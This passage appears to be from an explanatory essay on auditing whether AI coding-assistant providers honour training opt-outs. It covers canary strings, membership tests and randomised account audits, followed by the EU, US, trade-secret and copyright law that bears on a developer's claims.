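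Training on related data can also make unseen text look like training data. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the new model assigned higher probability to scientific papers that neither model had trained on, because it had trained on other papers. This increase was larger than the effect of training on a paper itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data over 99.9% of the time. Likewise, a model trained on another company's echo-sounder code might assign higher probability to Mara's code without having trained on it.

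Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts doesn't solve this either. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random from a list. A model not trained on the novels would still rate "Harry Potter" as more likely than the rejected names, because its training data would include reviews and encyclopaedia articles about him.

This is a strong argument against treating a membership score as proof, but the score may still be a reason to investigate. The argument is weaker for open models like OLMo 2, because an outsider can train a reference model with the published data. Zhang and colleagues do accept three kinds of evidence.

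One test is verbatim extraction of a long, unpredictable text. Its estimated false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. If all five-digit decimals were equally plausible, trying 1,000 prompts would raise the chance of a false match for 0.73194 to about 1%. But 0.73194 is a measured constant, so someone else with similar equipment might have obtained the same value.

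Another test looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. It can detect the watermark in a model's output when as little as 5% of the training text carries it. One developer's code would be a far smaller share of the training text, and code allows less choice of words than prose.

The third is a canary, a unique random string planted in the data. This is the most practical choice for testing an opt-out.

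### How a canary works

A canary test starts before the session takes place:

1. The auditor writes a list of 1,000 strings in the same format, such as `tervane-48213`, and leaves a dated copy with someone both sides trust.
2. She draws one string at random. The other 999 stay unused.
3. She puts the chosen string into coding sessions, perhaps as the name of a calibration file, and keeps it out of everything else.
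4. When the provider releases a new model, she measures the loss on each of the 1,000 strings in the same surrounding code.
5. She sorts the strings by loss and finds the position of the one she planted.

If the provider never trained on the planted string, the model's training could not depend on which string she drew. Each of the 1,000 strings was equally likely to be drawn, so the planted string would rank first by chance once in 1,000 times and in the top ten 1% of the time. In general, its chance of ranking in the top *k* of *N* strings would be at most *k*/*N*.

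The auditor can calculate this error rate without training another model or knowing anything about the training data. The calculation holds even if the model happens to favour one of the strings, because the random draw was unlikely to pick that string.

The auditor still has to count every test she runs. If she tries 20 models and reports only the best result, the chance that the canary ranks first by luck at least once rises to about 2%. She can check a result with a second canary from a new list, since the chance of both ranking first by luck is one in a million. The list has to be new because measuring the losses on the first one sent all 1,000 strings to the provider.

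Ranking first is evidence that the string reached training, but it doesn't show how. A colleague might have opened the file from an account that allowed training. The auditor should also run the test from a fresh account with search and memory turned off, because otherwise the assistant might retrieve the string.

The design of a canary affects how easily a test can detect it. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) compared several kinds in a model trained on 210 billion tokens. Canaries made from rare tokens were the easiest to detect, followed by model-generated text and then random tokens. Showing the model a rare-token canary 16 times instead of once doubled the measured risk. A loss test did not detect ordinary text that appeared once.

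### Testing an opt-out with randomly assigned accounts

A canary can show that a model trained on one account's data. To test the opt-out, an auditor could open 200 accounts and randomly assign 100 to allow training and 100 to opt out. Each account would get its own canary, drawn from its own list of 1,000, and would run the same coding tasks on the same dates. After the next model release, the auditor would count how many canaries in each group ranked in the top ten of their lists. If the model had trained on neither group, she would expect about one in each.

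| Opted-in canaries in the top ten | Opted-out canaries in the top ten | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 1 of 100 | The provider trains on sessions and the opt-out works, at least for most accounts |
| 30 of 100 | 28 of 100 | The opt-out has little or no effect |
| 30 of 100 | 8 of 100 | Some opted-out sessions are getting through |
| 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 | The test cannot tell |

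The third row would be serious evidence against the provider, because eight or more would occur by luck less than once in 100,000 audits.

Because the strings are drawn at random, the auditor can calculate how often one would rank high by chance. Assigning the accounts at random means that a difference between the groups probably comes from the setting and not from, say, the provider ignoring new accounts. The auditor also needs the unused strings, because if the provider trained on both groups equally, their scores would match and comparing only the two groups would not detect the training.

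The accounts that allow training also show whether the test is sensitive enough. If the test doesn't detect their canaries, the auditor can't conclude anything from a negative result for the opted-out group.

An audit of this size would miss rare failures. If the provider wrongly included 2% of opted-out accounts, and the test detected 30% of the canaries that reached training, the auditor would expect about 1.6 opted-out canaries in the top ten instead of one, a difference she could not distinguish from chance.

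The opted-out accounts must also not be used to give feedback, because some providers' opt-outs don't cover it. Mireshghallah and Li warn that even choosing between two answers when the assistant asks which is better can count as feedback.

No one appears to have published an audit of this kind for a commercial coding assistant. The closest work uses models that researchers trained themselves.

### Obstacles outside the laboratory

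The auditor needs token probabilities to measure the loss. Some providers offer them through their APIs, but others hide them, and a provider can withdraw them later. Without them, she has to request many outputs and count how often each string appears. If even the planted string appears on average only once in 100,000 outputs, most runs of 10,000 requests would not produce it.

Filters may remove the canary before training. A random string can look like a password, and software that discards unusual text may reject the whole session. A canary that resembles ordinary code is more likely to survive but may leave a weaker trace. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which unusual canaries show the worst-case risk but natural-looking ones may better reassure users about data like their own. The paper proposes having a language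 model write the canaries, with settings that make the model's output more varied.

The auditor may also have too few sessions. In the OLMo 2 experiment, every inserted document was used in training, but a provider might select only one eligible session in ten. The average difference between the groups would then be about a tenth as large. Because the number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, it would rise from 87 to roughly 8,700. Repeating the canary within each session would help if the copies were not removed as duplicates.

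Random strings are much less useful for detecting whether documents were used in reinforcement learning. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, simulated a provider that promises to keep users' documents out of reinforcement learning. They trained some models without the documents, as promised, and others with them. Random strings in the documents barely distinguished the two groups, with an AUC of 0.54.

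The team had more success with a test that used a rare marker. They put the marker in some documents and, whenever it was present, gave better ratings to answers that contained a distinctive pattern, such as a certain run of emoji. If the provider trained on the documents, the model became slightly more likely to use the pattern when the marker appeared. The test caught 67% of the models trained on the documents despite the promise, while wrongly flagging no more than 10% of the others. The 67% estimate has a wide interval, from 33% to 77%.

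This method would be difficult to use on a commercial assistant. The canaries made up 1% of the training examples, and the signal disappeared below 0.1%. In a training set of 31,000 examples, 1% is only 310. But if Cursor trained on all of the more than 400 million requests Tab receives each day, an auditor would need over four million canaries a day to reach 1%. The method also depends on feedback, which the opted-out accounts have to avoid. The auditor might be able to use accepted and rejected suggestions instead.

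Zhang and colleagues' objection applies here too. Chen and colleagues set their threshold using models they knew had been trained as promised, and an outsider has no such copies of a commercial model. She could avoid this problem by drawing the marker at random from a long list and comparing it with the unused markers, as with an ordinary canary.

Finding no trace of a session does not prove that the provider excluded it from training. In the OLMo 2 experiment, tests without a reference model performed close to chance on documents known to be in the training data. Later training can also weaken a trace. Documents inserted early in that experiment kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the training stage. The further training that turns such a model into an assistant removed much less, leaving 89% of the average effect.

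### What an auditor could do with the training records

An auditor with access to the training data could search for a session directly. Banaei and colleagues did this to check that their documents were new. They searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for passages of 40 words or more that also appeared in their documents, and removed 156 candidates that matched. Mara's function is short, so the auditor could search for `quillback_offset` instead.

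| Question | Outside auditor with canaries | Auditor with training records |
|---|---|---|
| Did the provider train on a planted session? | May find strong evidence, but a null result is inconclusive | Can search for the planted string |
| Did it train on a session from last year with no canary? | Can prove it only in unusual cases, such as verbatim extraction | Can search for the code or trace the session |
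| How often does the opt-out fail? | Can detect large failures | Can count failures across all opted-out accounts |
| What does the auditor have to trust? | That the provider did not recognise and exclude the test accounts | That the records are complete |

Direct access would help most with reinforcement learning and with sessions that a provider used only once, because the auditor would not need to find a trace in the model. She could still miss a session that the provider had summarised or rewritten before training. If the provider had used the session only to train a reward model, she would also need the reward model's training records.

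With the provider's cooperation, an auditor could also measure how often membership tests give false positives. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes model owners running such tests themselves before release. A provider could randomly hold back some sessions from users who allow training, then compare them with the sessions it used. Both groups would come from the same users and period, which would avoid the misleading comparisons outsiders have to rely on. The Hubble models of Wei and colleagues allow the same comparison because the passages left out of their training data were also chosen at random.

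The auditor would still have to check that the provider had handed over all of its records, and canaries could help. If a planted string ranked first in the finished model but appeared nowhere in the records, some of the records would most likely be missing.

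## What the law requires of providers and users

If an auditor found Mara's session in a provider's training records, that would show the provider had used it for training. Whether that use was lawful would depend on what the provider had promised her, what the session contained and which country's rules applied.

### The promise behind the switch

Contract law gives a training opt-out its most direct legal force. If a provider promises in its terms to keep opted-out sessions out of training and then trains on one, it has broken the contract, even if the model never reproduces any of the developer's code.

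Mara might recover little even if she won such a case. She would have to show what the breach cost her, and consumer terms usually limit what a user can recover. OpenAI's US terms, for example, have capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. On a plan costing $20 a month, the cap would be $240, even though her work on echo sounders took two years.

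The opt-out setting also affects copyright. Until Mara opts out, GitHub's licence to train on her inputs lets it copy her code for that purpose. After she opts out, GitHub would need another justification to do so, such as fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission.

### Personal data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies regardless of what the provider has promised. A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and a provider that wants to train on sessions has three realistic options. It can ask for consent, which the user can withdraw. It can argue that it needs the data to perform its contract with the user, but this argument is stronger for answering a prompt than for improving a future model. Or it can rely on its "legitimate interest", which does not require consent.

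In its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, sets out three conditions for relying on legitimate interest. The company must be pursuing a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. The guidelines are a consultation draft about data collected from websites, but the same three conditions apply to coding sessions.

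An opt-out can help a provider meet the third condition. The Board's Opinion 28/2024, of December 2024, lists an unconditional opt-out among the measures that can shift the balancing test in a company's favour. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could object. Training on private coding sessions would be harder to justify, since people do not expect strangers to see those sessions.

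People also have a right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR when a company relies on legitimate interest. They must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop processing their data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. This right is narrower than the opt-outs most providers offer, which don't require a reason, but a provider cannot remove it by changing its terms. Ignoring a valid objection can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

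Under the Board's 2024 opinion, a company can treat a finished model as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, whether someone examines the weights or sends it prompts. Regulators can order a company that trained a model unlawfully to delete the training data or even the model.

### Source code as personal data

These rules protect Mara's code only so far as it is personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Her name in a comment qualifies, and so does a record of what she typed and when, as long as it is linked to her account. The number 0.73194 does not qualify, because it relates to how sound travels through water rather than to her.

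She could therefore object to the use of her session, and the provider could respond by removing everything that identifies her but keeping the function. Lawyers could argue that code reveals something about its author, but that argument gets weaker as the link to the author disappears. Confidentiality alone does not make a company's trade secrets personal data.

### The amendment that member states backed

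In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new Article 88c to settle whether companies can use legitimate interest for AI. The article is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Irish law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) quotes its central wording, which states that processing needed to develop or operate an AI system "may be pursued for legitimate interests". The proposed safeguards include greater transparency and an unconditional right to object, according to a Council of the EU paper.

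Member states took nearly a year to agree on a response. In April 2026, they opposed the new article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as closed. By September, a leaked draft from the Irish presidency had revived the idea as Article 88bis. *Students are not for Data Mining* (ETUCE, 2026), a statement by European teachers' unions, says that draft dropped several of the Commission's safeguards, including the right to object. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that a later draft added a reference to the right to object under Article 21, which some countries had asked for.

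Ambassadors from the member states agreed the text on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The GDPR is unchanged for now, although some reports describe the text as an approved change to it. The official document, number 14756/26, describes the text as a "mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament", as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and the two sides then have to negotiate a final version.

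| | Current GDPR | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Council's mandate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest as a basis for AI training | Possible, but disputed | Stated in Article 88c | Stated in Article 88bis |
| Right to object | Article 21, with grounds | Unconditional | Article 21, with grounds |
| Status | In force | Proposal | Negotiating position |

The second row matters most for opt-outs. The Commission's version would have given people a legal right to keep their personal data out of AI training without having to explain why. Under the Council's version, offering such an opt-out would remain voluntary unless a provider needed one to meet the balancing test.

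Max Schrems, founder of the privacy group noyb, calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that the text would make it almost automatically lawful to use personal data for AI, including data people entered decades ago. The group also says the references to existing safeguards add nothing, because those rules would apply anyway.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the text more mildly. He points out that Article 88bis refers to the ordinary rule on legitimate interest, so a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people affected. He also reads the right to object as applying whatever legal basis the company used. This would slightly extend the right, since Article 21 does not normally cover processing based on consent or a contract.

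These readings differ over how many of the three conditions the new article would settle. If it only confirms that developing AI is a legitimate interest, a provider would still have to show that it needed Mara's personal data and that her interests did not outweigh its own. If regulators and courts treat it as a sign that AI companies should normally win the balancing test, noyb's fear is much more justified. The Council's wording keeps the test, so noyb's word "automatically" seems too strong. But ETUCE's worry that the article would tilt the balance is reasonable, because a company could cite a law written for its purpose.

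Supporters mainly want certainty. In September, 13 business and consumer groups wrote to the Council asking for a binding legal basis. Their letter, IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026), argues that unclear rules lead to different interpretations in different countries and discourage small companies from building AI in Europe. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reaches a similar view and counts the Commission's version among three "genuine gains".

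The change may have less practical effect than either side suggests. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* notes that privacy lawyers were already fairly confident that companies could rely on legitimate interest for training, and could point to the Board's 2024 opinion. However, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in a survey of 114 compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed the change and 20% supported it.

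The vote of 21 October does not reliably show which governments want the AI clause. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, but noyb counts Germany among the clause's supporters. Germany objected to other matters, such as the lack of an impact assessment. In Parliament, the two members leading the work openly disagree. Marina Kaljurand says she will accept no compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda". The clause could therefore still change a great deal.

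### Changes of terms in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including breaking a privacy promise.

In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that they might be acting unfairly or deceptively if they began using customers' data for AI training and told customers only through a surreptitious, retroactive amendment to their terms. The FTC had applied the same principle in 2004, when it brought a case against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to rent out customers' information, but later changed its policy and rented out information it had already collected. It settled the case.

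GitHub's and Anthropic's recent changes are harder to challenge on this ground because both companies announced them in advance and excluded old, inactive sessions. The case would be stronger against a provider that trained on years of stored sessions after promising not to, or one that hid the change in a long document.

The FTC has also made companies delete models. Everalbum, a photo app company, told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most users. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete the models it had developed with users' photos. Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, accepted a similar requirement in 2023 after the FTC accused it of using customers' videos to train algorithms without consent.

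Deleting the model would help Mara more than $240 would, since it would remove whatever the model had memorised. But companies agreed to these orders in settlements, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose them on an unwilling company. The models in those cases were also far smaller and cheaper to replace than the ones behind today's coding assistants. Mara could complain to the FTC but could not sue under the FTC Act.

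Private lawsuits over training by default have set little legal precedent so far. In January 2025, a LinkedIn Premium customer accused the company of sharing private messages for AI training through a setting that was on by default. He dropped the case within days, after LinkedIn showed his lawyers that it had not used private messages that way, so no judge ruled on whether the default was lawful. In November 2025, customers of Figma, which makes design software, filed a proposed class action accusing it of training on their designs without proper permission. Figma denied the claim. This case is closer to Mara's situation because designs made in Figma are often unpublished commercial work.

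In *Ambriz v. Google*, a federal judge in California required plaintiffs to show less. People who had phoned companies using Google's customer-service AI said that Google had listened in unlawfully. In February 2025, the judge let the case proceed because Google's terms allowed it to use the calls to improve its AI, without requiring the callers to show that it had done so. That would greatly help anyone who cannot see a provider's training data, but the case rested on a law against eavesdropping by outsiders. Mara sends her session to the provider herself, so she would struggle to argue that the provider was eavesdropping.

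### Trade secrets and the training setting

Trade-secret law covers the parts of Mara's work that data protection law does not. Under US federal law, information qualifies as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. EU law has a similar test. Her constant could qualify, and so could the idea of correcting for depth before smoothing, if sonar engineers don't already commonly know it.

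No court seems to have ruled on whether developers who use a coding assistant with training switched on have taken reasonable measures to keep their work secret, and there are respectable arguments on both sides.

Companies routinely store secrets on other companies' computers without losing legal protection, because the law requires only reasonable measures to keep them secret. Mara could say that she kept her repository private, that the provider promised to protect her data, and that a model is unlikely to reproduce a function it saw once. Sonar engineers still don't know her constant unless a model does reproduce the function.

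An opponent would reply that she let the provider use her secret for its own purposes, in a product it offers to her competitors. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential. A privacy policy that allows training does not seem to impose such an obligation. And if she could have kept her code out of training by turning off a free setting, she would struggle to show that leaving it on was reasonable care.

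Courts have considered similar terms when deciding whether AI conversations are confidential for other purposes. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant could not claim attorney-client privilege for documents he had written with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on conversations and disclose them to others. In the same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a judge in Michigan refused to make a woman hand over the ChatGPT material she had prepared for her lawsuit. Such material normally loses its protection only when it is likely to reach the other side.

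Trade-secret law is closer to the New York case, because it also depends on whether the owner kept the information confidential. But I would not conclude from that case that protection is lost, because the test for reasonable measures considers everything the owner did to protect the information. Opting out improves Mara's position but doesn't make it safe, because she may still have disclosed the code to a company that owes her no duty of confidence. A business contract with a confidentiality clause would protect her considerably better.

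### Pasting other people's code

Providers also protect themselves against users who share code that isn't theirs. Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer terms both require users to warrant, or formally promise, that they have the rights needed to submit their inputs. This promise covers an employer's code pasted in with an error message, though few developers think about that when they paste it.

An employee's code usually belongs to the employer. If Tomas works for a sonar company and uses his personal coding-assistant account on its code, he may break both his promise to the provider and his duty of confidence to the company. Turning training off might not help him, because many confidentiality agreements forbid any disclosure to an outside company without approval.

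A contractor may own the code she writes, unless her contract transfers it, but she usually doesn't own her client's files and specifications. If she has signed a confidentiality agreement, she needs to know whether it allows her to share that material with an AI provider as an approved supplier.

The warranty doesn't give the provider rights that the user never had. Tomas cannot license Mara's copyright to GitHub by leaving his training setting on. She could still object to the copying, although the provider might argue fair use. Her trade-secret claim would be harder, since the provider may have had no reason to know that the code was secret or that Tomas lacked permission. If she wrote to the provider, it could no longer plead ignorance about any later use.

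### The Copilot programmers' case

In 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex (then the name of an OpenAI coding model). The case has led to the most important appeal ruling on coding assistants so far, but the ruling is narrow.

The programmers relied on Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name or the terms of a licence. Open-source authors often let anyone reuse their code if this information stays with it. The programmers said that Copilot reproduced their code without that information.

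On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the dismissal of that claim. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) distinguishes between removing information from an existing copy and producing a new work that never contained it. The court found that the programmers had described producing a new work, which Section 1202(b) does not cover.

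The plaintiffs had another theory, that the companies had removed the information from the code before training on it. The court refused to consider it because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the plaintiffs had not made it clear enough that they wanted to pursue it. Nobody therefore knows whether it would have succeeded.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the ruling. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) describes the programmers' claim as an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. That reading of the statute may be right, but the ruling does not decide whether a coding assistant infringes copyright when it reproduces someone's code.

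The ruling is of limited use to Mara because the case was about code from public repositories. The assistants were known to have trained on such code, and it often carried a licence that a court could look for in the output. Her private file has no licence notice, so even a win for the programmers might not have helped her.

The court held that the programmers could sue without waiting to be injured, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. That holding could help Mara, but she would still have to explain why she thought a provider had trained on her session, whereas the programmers could largely take it for granted that their code had been used for training.

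### When a model counts as a copy

The model itself might also count as a copy of her code under copyright law. If it does, the provider could infringe her rights by keeping or distributing the model, even before Jonas types anything.

European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model can count as a copy of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT's models contained copies of song lyrics, which had appeared in the outputs. That same month, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. Lemley and Cooper report that US courts have not yet faced the question.

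They expect US courts to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. But a model might produce a passage nearly every time or almost never, and neither the statute nor earlier cases set a threshold for how likely the output has to be.

By this reasoning, whether the model counts as a copy of Mara's function would depend on the same probabilities as the risk of a leak. If a short, ordinary prompt produced the function 74% of the time, a court could reasonably find that the model contained it. If the function appeared once in a billion attempts, the model probably would not count as a copy, even if a statistical test showed that the provider had trained on her session. Between those extremes, a court would have to decide how many attempts are too many and whether a prompt that already includes half the function is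 a fair test.

Lemley and Cooper call this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. It is also odd for providers, because the same weights might count as a copy once somebody finds a clever prompt, even though the model hasn't changed. Lemley discloses that he has represented AI companies in some of the cases the article discusses and that he currently has no clients. The argument can also count against those companies, since a model that readily recites a book would contain a copy of it.

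A provider copies a developer's session when adding it to the training set, even if no copy remains in the model. In 2025, two federal judges in California held that copying books to train language models was fair use. A judge in Delaware held that it was not fair use for Ross Intelligence, a legal research company, to train a competing product on Thomson Reuters' material. The Third Circuit has since ruled against Ross on appeal, but stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. None of these cases involved private work that the defendant had promised not to use. Courts have traditionally been less willing to excuse the copying of unpublished work.

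### What a developer would have to prove

Suppose Jonas publishes software containing 0.73194, and Mara had opted out. Her possible claims require quite different evidence.

| Claim | What Mara would have to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract by the provider | The terms and her setting on the day of the session, and that the provider trained on it | The provider holds the training records, and its terms may limit damages |
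| Breach of the GDPR | That the provider used her personal data without a valid basis or ignored her objection | The function itself is probably not personal data |
| Misuse of a trade secret by the provider | That the method was secret, that she took reasonable measures, and that the provider used or disclosed it without permission | Whether she lost protection by sending it to the assistant |
| Misuse of a trade secret by Jonas | The same secrecy, and that he knew or had reason to know how it reached him | He accepted an ordinary suggestion in good faith |
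| Copyright infringement | That she owns the code and that someone copied its protected expression | The function is short, and copyright does not cover its constant or method |

Copyright may be one of the weakest claims, though it looks like the most natural. If Jonas's version has new names and a new structure, it may contain nothing that copyright protects, since copyright doesn't cover facts, such as a measured value, or methods, such as correcting before smoothing. She would also normally have to register the work before suing in the United States, and few people register a private repository.

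Trade-secret law protects the method itself, but not against someone who worked it out independently. Jonas could defeat the claim by showing his own measurements, dated before he used the assistant. If he got the constant from the assistant, he would probably be innocent at first. Once Mara told him where it came from, he could be liable for continuing to use it, unless he had already committed heavily to it.

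A civil court in the United States would decide whether the developer's account is more likely than not to be true, a lower standard than the near-certainty that scientists ask for. It can combine evidence that would be weak in isolation, such as a matching constant, an unusual order of operations and the date of a model release. It can also order the provider to produce records that no outsider could otherwise see, which is how experts came to search millions of chat logs in the New York copyright cases. But she would first need enough evidence to stop a judge from dismissing the case, and a resemblance alone might not suffice.

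In Europe, a developer could begin without a lawsuit by asking the provider for a copy of her personal data and complaining to a regulator if it refused. The GDPR makes the provider responsible for showing that it complied, which helps a developer who can't inspect its servers.

Whichever claim she chose, she would have to move quickly. Anthropic's 30-day retention limit for opted-out consumer sessions, for instance, might pass before she noticed Jonas's software. She should save the session, the terms and a dated screenshot of the setting, then ask the provider in writing to preserve its records.
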